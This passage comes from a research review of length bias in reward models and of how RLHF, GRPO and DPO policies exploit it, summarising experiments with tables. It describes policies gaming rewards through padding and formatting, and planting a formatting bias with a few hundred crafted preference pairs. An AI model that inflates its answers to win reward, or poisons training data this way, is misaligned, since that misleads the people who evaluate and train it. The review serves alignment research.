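For AllenAI-Llama-8B, this raised accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left accuracy on concise ones almost the same. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to 46.6%, so its earlier success on them had come from their length or something correlated with length. Skywork-Llama-8B barely changed. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

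The correlation between score and length can be a misleading measure of whether the correction reduced length bias. On RewardBench 2, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correction removed most of a penalty on verbose answers, but the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44, which looks like a worse length bias.

A reward model can represent length without rewarding it. A simple classifier could tell verbose solutions from concise ones almost perfectly using the internal representations of the four newer models. It was less accurate using those of DeBERTa, the only one of the five models that favoured the verbose solutions.

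The researchers also tested best-of-n selection with 64 answers per prompt. For AlpacaEval, they computed new directions from the longest and shortest answers to a separate set of prompts. Four of the five corrected reward models selected better answers than their original versions, with length-controlled win rates between 51% and 54%. The fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, had a win rate of 46%. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with almost all of the gain coming from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The newer models changed little because they had little length bias among ordinary solutions to the same question.

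### The shape of the relation

An earlier calculation assumed that every extra token adds the same amount to the reward, which would mean a policy could always gain by writing more. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the relationship between length and reward from data in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained reward models based on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 30,000 HH-RLHF pairs, then fitted a second network of about 6,400 parameters to the scores.

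The tiny network receives only the number of tokens in an answer. It converts this number into 32 values using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, which let it fit a curve, and outputs a predicted reward. Training maximises the correlation between this prediction and the reward model's score. The curve with the highest correlation is the average score at each length, up to a change of scale, so the method recovers the shape of the relation without assuming a straight line.

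Below 100 tokens, the reward rose almost in proportion to length. Beyond that, the curve flattened and sometimes sloped slightly downward. A policy trained against such a reward would have a strong incentive to expand a 40-token answer but little incentive to expand a 200-token one. The plotted curves end at around 300 tokens, so they don't show how the reward model would score much longer answers.

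The curve still shows only a correlation between length and score. The average score at each length includes any reward that longer answers deserve, as well as differences between prompts. Very short replies in these conversations may often be unhelpful, which would make the curve rise steeply at the start even without length bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer detailed answers, so the right correlation may not be zero.

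To correct the reward model, they continue training it on the sum of the usual Bradley-Terry loss and the absolute correlation between its scores and the fitted curve. Training switches between the reward model and the tiny network every eight steps, so that the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

On test pairs, the ordinary reward models seem to have favored longer answers more often than people did. People chose the longer answer in about 58% of pairs. The Qwen reward model matched their choice in 80.7% of those pairs, but in only 56.9% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer. If ties in length are rare, it scored the longer answer higher in about 65% of all pairs. The corresponding figure for Gemma is 69%. After the correction, the figures are about 57% for Qwen and 54% for Gemma.

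Some exaggeration is unavoidable when a reward model is used to choose one answer over another. In the 55% example, even a perfectly fitted reward model ranks the longer answer first every time. Best-of-n selection uses only this ranking, as does DPO when a reward model supplies labels of 0 and 1.

### Correcting the reward and keeping the rest

Zhao and colleagues used the original and corrected reward models in two ways. For best-of-n selection, each reward model chose among eight answers from the SFT model. For DPO, each one relabelled the same 8,000 pairs, and the researchers trained a policy on each set of labels with identical settings. Win rates on AlpacaEval are against the SFT model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

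| Use and base model | Tokens, original reward | Tokens, corrected reward | Length-controlled win rate, original | Length-controlled win rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, Qwen2.5 7B | 148 | 125 | 68.3% | 72.6% |
| Best of 8, Gemma 2 9B | 179 | 123 | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| DPO, Qwen2.5 7B | 254 | 174 | 58.6% | 62.2% |
| DPO, Gemma 2 9B | 267 | 189 | 57.4% | 59.5% |

These comparisons change the reward and keep the starting model, prompts and training method the same, so they are good evidence that reward model scores can affect output length. The best-of-n result is especially clear because selection doesn't train the policy, so no training loss could affect length. In the DPO runs, the corrected labels made answers about 30% shorter. The correction may have changed more than the reward for length, because further training could also have altered the reward for any feature that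 accompanies length.

The corrected reward also shortened answers in a GRPO run, from 1,285 characters to 999, and raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.8% to 67.4%. With a reward model trained on a more varied dataset, best-of-n answers were only 2% shorter, but the length-controlled win rate still rose from 62.0% to 66.6%. Most of that gain must have come from choosing different answers of about the same length.

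The curve itself may matter less than the researchers suggest. When they replaced the tiny network with a straight line, the best-of-n win rate for Qwen was 71.7%, less than a percentage point below the full method, and the answers were slightly shorter. A polynomial curve did worse than no correction. Correcting for length also raised the Bradley-Terry loss from 0.530 to 0.566, so the reward model predicted human choices with less confidence or accuracy once it could rely less on length.

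### How little biased data is enough

In the HH-RLHF data, the preference for long answers appears in tens of thousands of pairs, but a rarer feature can create a strong bias from far fewer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, used a form of the rewriting design to study formatting. They removed a feature such as bold text from answers without changing the wording, then asked several reward models and AI judges to choose between the versions. An unbiased judge would pick each version half the time.

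FsfairX, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, scored the bold version higher 95.5% of the time. It learned this strong preference from a small imbalance in its training data, where bold text appeared in 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of the others.

The researchers then created such biases on purpose. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, deleted those that contained the feature, and added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct as a reward model on each mixture.

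| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Picks the bold version | Picks the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 pairs. So few are enough because the rest of the data contain no examples of the feature that could contradict them. The two answers in each added pair also differ in no other way, so training can keep lowering the loss by raising the reward for lists. For length, a hundred extra pairs would probably change little, because almost every preference pair contains answers of different lengths, and in HH-RLHF the shorter one wins about two times in five. The experiment shows how sensitive reward models are to rare, consistent patterns, but its figures are not estimates for length.

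Policies quickly exploited the planted biases. For the main training runs, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained on data with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, together more than the 1% in their headline claim. They trained a Llama 3 8B SFT model with either one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts or three rounds of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts each. After its first round, the iterative policy used about as much bold text and as many lists as the policy trained on all 60,000 prompts in one round. The later rounds pushed it well beyond that level, although both methods queried the reward model the same number of times. PPO also produced more of this formatting than single-round DPO.

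Iterative DPO makes this round-by-round growth possible, and the researchers also updated the reference model after each round. Lists and headings use tokens, so a bias towards formatting could make answers longer even if the reward model had no length bias.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, so both the length of the steps and the number of steps can affect its scores. *CoLD* (2025) used the rewriting design to test the effect of step length. It extended individual steps in mathematical solutions without changing their meaning or correctness, then scored both versions with the same process reward model. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

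*LUCID* (2026) reports the opposite for GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model acting as a judge of reasoning steps. It accepted steps of up to 200 characters as correct 7 to 10 percentage points less often than it should have, and longer steps about 30 points less often. This correlation may not be due to length itself, because long steps tend to come late in a solution, where GPT-5-mini was harsher anyway, and they often contain calculations, which are harder to check. The result doesn't conflict with CoLD's, because a judge could mark down a difficult step and still score a padded version of it higher.

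How the number of steps affects the reward depends on how developers combine the step scores. If every step scores 0.9, adding the scores gives 4.5 for a five-step solution and 9 for a ten-step one, which rewards extra steps. Multiplying them gives 0.59 and 0.35, which penalises extra steps, and taking the lowest score gives 0.9 for both. Scoring errors can also encourage extra steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that existing models label too many steps correct. In PRM800K, a widely used training set, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. A policy that earns credit for each plausible step could therefore increase its reward by adding steps that don't improve the answer.

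### Generative reward models

A generative reward model writes a judgement in words, often with reasons, instead of only producing a number. In principle it can identify padding, but it can still be biased towards appearance. In Zhang and colleagues' formatting test, one such model, Skywork-Critic, picked the version with bold text 99% of the time and the version with a list 89% of the time.

The closest evidence on length comes from general-purpose AI judges, which work in much the same way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five of them on pairs in which one answer had extra text. Three favoured the expanded answer, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44, where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. On other pairs, where the shorter answer was missing content, all five judges picked the complete one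 at least 88% of the time. In these tests, GPT-4o and the Claude model preferred the longer answer only when it added content. The other three recognised complete answers just as well, but a policy trained on their judgements could also earn reward by padding.

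## Reinforcement learning runs that test the link to verbose outputs

A reward model's bias toward length makes answers longer only if the policy learns to exploit that bias during training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a series of PPO runs to test whether the policy does so.

### PPO on three datasets

The researchers built their policies and reward models on Llama 7B, an open model from 2023, and chose three datasets whose labels come from different sources. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies with synthetic labels. A language model wrote both replies, and the one written under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counts as rejected.

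| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

Answers grew on all three datasets, but not in proportion to the labels' preference for longer answers. That preference is weakest in WebGPT, where it is close to the 55% of the earlier example, yet WebGPT's reward model scores follow length most closely and its policy's answers grew the most. This may be because the reward model agrees with only 61.5% of the labels. It has learned little about quality, so even a modest bonus for length can account for most of the differences between its scores.

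Two token limits affect these averages. At test time, generation stopped at 256 tokens, so nearly all the Stack answers must have reached the limit, and their length without it is unknown. During training, WebGPT answers stopped at 156 tokens, but the finished policy averaged 230 at test time. It cannot have earned reward for text beyond the 156th token. Training probably made the end token less likely at every position, so the policy kept writing when the limit was higher.

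Printed examples show both padding and improvement. Asked why adults don't roll off the bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO policy mentioned muscle control, discomfort, fear of falling, a preference for one position and medical conditions, then concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but then spent several sentences explaining why a magnet would not help with the other three.

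### Reward gained without extra length

Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the two models' rewards within each bin to find out how much of the improvement in reward came with the added length. They averaged the improvements within bins, weighted by the number of answers in each, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

Suppose the SFT model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1. After PPO, the policy writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1. The overall average rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, but the average within each length group rises by only 0.1. The non-length reward gain is a seventh of the total, and the rest comes from writing more long answers.

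| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the total | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain disappears when answers of similar length are compared. The largest share of the gain remains on Stack, perhaps because its answers started near the token limit and couldn't get much longer.

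The WebGPT figure is based on few answers of comparable length, since the PPO policy rarely wrote answers as short as the SFT model's. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for policies trained with a stronger KL penalty, whose answer lengths overlapped more with the SFT model's. The share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15% on WebGPT and fell to 19% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on both.

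Like the regressions for human judgements, this calculation counts any reward for useful extra content as a reward for length. It also uses only the reward model's scores, which may not have reflected improvements in quality.

### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of 0.64, one of 156 gets 1 and one of 230 gets 0.53. The paper also tests a simpler way to get long answers, which is to sample eight from the SFT model and keep the longest.

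AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators that run on OpenAI models, compared each result with the SFT model. The table gives mean length in tokens and the win rate against the SFT model on 500 prompts.

| Source of answers | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| The same without a KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
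| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

Policies trained for length alone did about as well as those trained on a learned reward. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

The use of an AI judge limits what we can conclude from this result. If the simulated annotators also favour long answers, a policy can win by writing longer ones, and the evaluation may miss any other improvement from the learned reward. The researchers acknowledge that the metric may have a length bias, and they had no human evaluation to compare it with.

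Length bias in the judge cannot explain all of these results, though. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers were longer than the answers from length-only PPO but won no more than half of their comparisons. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty steers the policy away from repetitive filler, which the SFT model would rarely write, and towards more descriptive text. The runs without the penalty did worse on these two datasets, as expected if they are right. On Stack, choosing the longest answer worked nearly as well as any training.

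The WebGPT column also suggests that much of the length of standard PPO's answers was verbosity. Length-only PPO won 56% of comparisons with 118 tokens per answer. Standard PPO won 58% with nearly twice as many tokens, and the judge may well have favoured the extra length.

### Changing the PPO stage

If the reward model causes answers to grow longer, changes to PPO should slow that growth without removing the incentive. Singhal and colleagues tried four such changes. The first raised β, the strength of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12. The second normalised rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. The third added a length penalty that grows by one standard deviation of the rewards each time an answer gets longer by the SFT model's typical length. The fourth replaced answers more than 24 tokens over that typical length with other samples during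 training.

The next table gives mean length and the win rate against standard PPO. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, SFT model only | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Normalised rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |
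| Long answers omitted | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |

Every successful run still produced longer answers than the SFT model. The stronger KL penalty cut the growth on WebGPT from 130 tokens to 20, as expected if a small β amplifies a length bonus, but it made no difference on RLCD. Two WebGPT runs kept answers below 130 tokens and had win rates within two percentage points of 50% against standard PPO, which is further evidence that the extra hundred tokens in standard PPO's answers added little.

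Four runs failed when the researchers penalised or excluded long answers. They take this as a sign that PPO had little to optimise other than length. The runs could also have failed because the constraints were too abrupt for PPO to train stably, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Changing the preference data

A more informative test leaves PPO unchanged and changes the pairs that train the reward model. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer was chosen as often as the shorter one. For example, there were as many pairs in which the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer than the rejected one as pairs in which it was 20 tokens shorter.

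In a second version, they added pairs that rank an answer to the prompt above a randomly selected answer to a different prompt. These pairs train the reward model to favor relevant answers, and an answer's length doesn't indicate whether it is relevant.

Each cell below gives the correlation between reward and length for the same prompt, then the policy's mean length and its win rate against standard PPO.

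| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72; 230 | 0.55; 257 | 0.67; 94 |
| Balanced by length | −0.13; no policy result | −0.09; 148, 57% | 0.62; 82, 44% |
| With random pairs added | 0.35; 139, 49% | 0.37; 256, 58% | 0.43; 112, 44% |

On Stack, balancing removed the reward model's correlation with length, and the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. The AI judge preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time, although they were 109 tokens shorter, so a judge bias toward longer answers would have lowered this figure. Both runs used the same starting model and algorithm. This is the study's best evidence that a reward model's length bias makes answers longer, although balancing also reduced the number of training pairs.

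Balancing did not work on every dataset. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model agreed with only 52.6% of the labels, close to chance, so it had learned little once the length signal was removed. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed, even though the labels no longer favoured longer answers.

Adding random pairs reduced the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without lowering the reward model's accuracy, but it did not consistently shorten answers. WebGPT answers fell from 230 tokens to 139, while RLCD answers grew from 94 to 112. A correlation measures how closely reward follows length, not how much reward rises with each extra token, so a weaker correlation need not mean a weaker incentive to write longer answers.

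A separate run with a reward for harmlessness served as a control. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO against this reward did not lengthen answers, so PPO does not inevitably make them longer, at least in this setup. However, the run's outputs eventually began to look strange.

### A small set of easy pairs

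Singhal and colleagues studied the training process to find out how a reward model can learn to favour length from balanced labels, as in the RLCD result. They trained reward models for five passes over each dataset. For every pair, they recorded the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's and averaged this difference over the last four passes.

For most pairs, the difference stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned almost nothing from them. The chosen answer was usually the longer one when the difference was large and positive, and mostly the shorter one when it was large and negative, meaning the reward model was confidently wrong. The researchers conclude that reward models learn little from most of the data and rely on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer is better. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where PPO also gained the least reward apart from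 length.

The pattern would look much the same whatever caused the bias. Any reward model that favours length will be confident when two answers differ greatly in length, and it will be right if the longer one was chosen and wrong if it wasn't. The plot therefore confirms the bias but doesn't show that easy pairs caused it.

Another experiment casts some doubt on the explanation that easy pairs are the main source of the bias. The researchers retrained the reward models on about half of the data, which they describe as the low-confidence examples. If the explanation were right, the correlation between reward and length should have fallen sharply. It fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Policies trained on these rewards still produced longer answers than the SFT model on every dataset.

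These results date from 2023, and the reward models were weak by later standards. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate than the 7-billion one, so the researchers did not think size was the main problem. Later developers improved the data as well as the models.

### GRPO with a newer reward model

Better reward models have not eliminated the growth in response length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained Qwen3 4B and 8B, with reasoning mode off, on prompts from a large public collection of human comparisons. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer reward model of the kind that *One Bias After Another* describes as trained to have no length bias.

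The researchers ran 400 steps of GRPO twice for each model, once with ordinary rewards and once with rewards rescaled by length. They then tested the policies on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto, using scores with no length correction, and AlpacaEval, using length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto tokens | Score | AlpacaEval tokens | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
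| Qwen3 4B, start | 1,139 | 66.6 | 737 | 40.1% |
| Standard GRPO | 2,374 | 85.8 | 1,993 | 33.9% |
| Rescaled rewards | 1,377 | 85.9 | 859 | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, start | 1,171 | 77.2 | 778 | 50.2% |
| Standard GRPO | 2,343 | 90.6 | 1,670 | 53.5% |
| Rescaled rewards | 1,178 | 92.8 | 765 | 55.8% |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, the 4B model followed the same pattern as the 8B one. Its answers doubled in length under standard GRPO and grew far less with rescaled rewards, with almost the same score. On AlpacaEval, however, the 4B model's answers became 2.7 times as long under standard GRPO, and its length-controlled win rate ended six points below where it started.

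The method multiplies each answer's reward R by a factor that depends on its length ℓ and the average length ℓ̄ of the answers sampled for the same prompt:

rescaled reward = R / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄)

With α at 0.33, the value for mathematics, a good answer with a reward of 0.9 keeps 0.77 if it is half the average length and 0.60 if it is one and a half times the average. A poor answer with a reward of 0.1 keeps 0.086 at the shorter length and 0.067 at the longer one. The shorter length therefore adds about 0.17 to the good answer's reward but only 0.02 to the poor one's. If developers instead subtract a fixed penalty per token, a poor answer gains as much from being shorter as a good one. In experiments with subtraction, answers shortened rapidly and the task reward fell at every penalty strength.

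Measuring each answer against the group average lets the length allowance vary with the prompt, so an answer to a question that needs detail is compared only with other answers to that question. To set α, the researchers run a short trial and choose the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always has an advantage of zero or more.

In the chat runs, α was just 0.00133, so an answer of average length keeps 99.87% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 99.73%. A penalty this small can still affect training, probably because of how the researchers computed R. They subtracted the raw score of a reference answer from that of the policy's answer and passed the result through the sigmoid function σ, which flattens out near 1. Beating the reference by 5 points gives a reward of 0.9933, and beating it by 6 gives 0.9975. That extra point adds about 0.004, while doubling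 the length lowers the reward by 0.0013. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, these small differences can drive the update.

Earlier in training, when the policy's answers are about as good as the references, an extra point adds about 0.23 to the reward, and the length penalty is tiny by comparison. This fits the way answers first grew longer and then became shorter as the scores levelled off.

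Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used the same reward model to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, but subtracted a penalty proportional to length. They ran each setting four times. Raising the penalty from zero to 8 points per 100 tokens cut average length from 204 tokens to 170. Changing the reward therefore changed the length of the policy's answers in repeated runs, though the drop was modest for such a large penalty.

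### Why a successful length penalty doesn't identify the cause

Rewarding brevity should shorten answers regardless of why they were long. The rescaling experiment therefore shows that the reward can control length, but not that the reward model's length bias caused the original doubling.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open reasoning model, describes a case in which a length-biased judge was not the main cause of longer responses. Responses grew rapidly during RLHF, but mostly in the reasoning before the answer. The generative reward model judged only the final answer, so a preference for long answers could not have directly rewarded the longer reasoning. Nvidia added a bonus for responses with shorter reasoning and shorter answers than others in their group, and verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

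*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also includes runs without a reward model. The researchers trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, standard GRPO raised the average response length, including reasoning, from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the average length fell from 13,213 tokens to 11,079 and accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. Rescaling reduced the averages to 1,764 and 7,923 tokens and gave higher accuracy on both sets. Since correct answers earned the same reward at any length, the growth on MATH500 must have come from the loss, the value of longer reasoning or some other part of the training.

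A cleaner test would replace the reward model with one that differs only in its length bias. The balanced Stack run comes close, as does the GRPO run by Zhao and colleagues, in which a corrected reward model reduced average length by 22%. These results suggest that length bias can explain a substantial part of the growth in length, but not that it explains all of it.

### AI judges, rubrics and larger models

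Recent runs with AI-judged rewards show similar growth in length, but they isolate its causes less well. *How2Everything* (2026) used GRPO to train models to write step-by-step instructions, with a pass-or-fail judgement as the main reward and a second reward for staying close to the length of a reference text. Qwen3 8B averaged 97 tokens with the second reward, the same as the references, and 149 without it. Qwen3 4B averaged 98 tokens with it and 130 without it.

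The researchers call the longer outputs verbosity hacking, but the 8B model scored 67.0 on their benchmark without the length reward and 48.6 with it. The benchmark used the same score as the training reward. This gap would appear if the judge overrated long instructions or if the instructions had become more complete. The runs without the length reward were also preliminary, so other settings may have differed.

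In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training with rubric scores as the reward. Across 500 prompts and eight stages of training, longer answers met more of the rubric items that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with the items that require something to be absent. The researchers note that each added claim carries some risk of error, and they do not say they have shown that the rubrics caused the growth.

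*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports runs that trained policies with a range of AI judges. On PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, answers grew longer with every judge used, from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900. The cap was 5,000 tokens, and by the end of training it cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. Growth under every judge rules out a quirk of one judge as the explanation, but not the reward design the runs shared or their lack of an effective KL penalty. The researchers say they cannot tell useful elaboration from padding in these data. Length can also drift down, as in another run where answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

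All the controlled comparisons above used policies of at most 8 billion parameters. Evidence for larger systems comes mainly from developers' own accounts. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, says that MiniMax's generative reward models favored longer outputs over concise ones that may have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The company varied the lengths in its training data, added adversarial examples and refined the architecture, but tests before training often failed to predict or prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began.

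The company therefore monitored the policy during training and immediately recalibrated the reward model if outputs grew longer without better task success or deeper reasoning. This supports the causal link at a much larger scale, since the developers saw the policy exploit the bias and changed the reward in response. But the report doesn't include output lengths before and after a recalibration, or a comparison run without one, so the size of the effect in a large model remains unknown.

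## DPO runs and same-data comparisons with reinforcement learning

In published runs, DPO often makes answers longer, although the amount varies greatly and some runs make them shorter. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so such exploitation cannot be the only reason that training lengthens answers.

### Long answers from nearly balanced pairs

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) carried out what they believe was the first study of length growth under DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model from 2023, and two sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's HH conversations and TL;DR, the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 study. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

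| Dataset | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 79.6 | 75.7 | about 74 |
| TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 | about 14 |

Chosen answers were only 5% longer than rejected ones in HH and 8% longer in TL;DR. After DPO, the policy's answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and many were longer than almost any answer the judges had compared. The researchers trained with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and answers grew longer as β fell.

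In one conversation, a user asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The SFT model answered "No." The DPO policy wrote about 120 words, suggesting that the user buy a driver's manual on Amazon and ending with praise for truck rental for reducing plastic packaging. A policy trained with the researchers' length correction said in 40 words that renters must have a licence and two and a half years of driving experience. Nothing in the conversation supports the experience requirement, yet GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred this answer to the one in the dataset.

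### Why a small gap can be enough

The 4-token gap in HH could explain a doubling. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the earlier bell-curve calculation applies. If each token adds a small amount c to the reward and the reference model's lengths have standard deviation s, the optimal policy's average length rises by c × s² / β. Judges who follow this reward choose answers that average about c × s² tokens longer than the ones they reject, so the increase is roughly the gap in the data divided by β.

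| Dataset | Gap in the data | Increase at β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 3.9 | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| TL;DR | 2.7 | 5 | 27 | 54 |

With β at 0.05, the average HH answer would double from about 78 tokens to 156. This estimate is rough because it assumes the SFT model's answers vary in length as much as the data do and the reward keeps rising linearly with length. For TL;DR, where the task limited summaries to 48 tokens, an estimated average of 60 or 90 tokens depends on rewards at lengths that judges rarely saw.

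### Length-regularised DPO

Park and colleagues' correction starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a penalty α for each token, so the policy maximises r(x, y) − α|y|, minus the usual KL penalty. The optimal policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β)

Solving for r, as in the original derivation of DPO, gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) + α|y|

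The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels as before. The length terms remain, and the loss for each pair becomes

−log σ(m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

where m is the margin in ordinary DPO, the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

The new term makes the policy learn more from pairs in which judges preferred the shorter answer. Apart from the constant β, the weight on a pair is σ(−m − α(|y_w| − |y_l|)). At the start of training m is zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50. With α at 0.01, the weight falls to 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

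With α at 0.01 for HH and 0.05 for TL;DR, average lengths rose slightly but stayed close to the SFT model's. On the bell-curve estimate, the labels in HH imply a bonus of 3.9/74², or about 0.0007 per token, so the penalty of 0.01 was more than ten times the bonus it was meant to offset. At the optimum, a penalty that large should have made answers much shorter, so the slight rise is surprising. Training evidently stopped far from the optimum, and something besides the labels' average preference for length was probably making answers longer.

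### Win rates, drift and early convergence

GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the chosen answers in the datasets. At the same β, the length penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant.

Regularised policies with a small β produced answers of about the same average length as ordinary DPO with β at 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. GPT-4's bias toward long answers therefore can't explain these gains.

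At the same average length, the regularised policies also had a higher KL divergence from the reference model than the unregularised ones, and across all runs KL and length were only weakly related. Raising β is therefore an inefficient way to shorten answers, since it also limits changes that improve them.

The length penalty may also help explain why, as Rafailov and colleagues had found, DPO reached its best performance on HH within a few hundred training steps and then stopped improving. Park and colleagues compared an ordinary DPO run with one regularised by the penalty, over two passes through the data. In the ordinary run, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of the first pass. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. In the regularised run, length barely grew and the win rate improved throughout. The regularised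 policy finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the ordinary policy's KL divergence.

The researchers suggest that ordinary DPO first learns to write longer answers, which score higher with a judge biased toward length, and then fails to learn subtler qualities. The two runs are consistent with this, but without human judges it's hard to tell how much of the early peak came from GPT-4's bias.

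Response length grew far less in a smaller experiment in the same paper. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, averaged 252 tokens on MT-Bench after supervised training on UltraFeedback, 276 after DPO and 269 after regularised DPO. The two DPO versions had nearly identical scores.

### Does the implicit reward favour length?

Park and colleagues attribute the growth in length to extrapolation, in which DPO's implicit reward, like a separate reward model, misjudges answers unlike those in the training data. They regressed the implicit reward on answer length for policies trained with β at 0.1. Length had little or no relation to the reward on answers from the datasets, but it accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation on answers that the policies had written themselves.

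This kind of correlation could arise without any learned preference for length, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. When the policy writes the answer, the average log ratio at each token is a KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is never negative, so longer answers tend to have higher implicit rewards. Answers from the dataset come from other models, so their log ratios can average zero or less.

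The correlation also appeared in the regularised policies, whose answers had hardly grown, so it is weak evidence for extrapolation. Extrapolation remains plausible, however, because the labels do not determine how likely very long answers should become.

### Later tests of DPO and the length penalty

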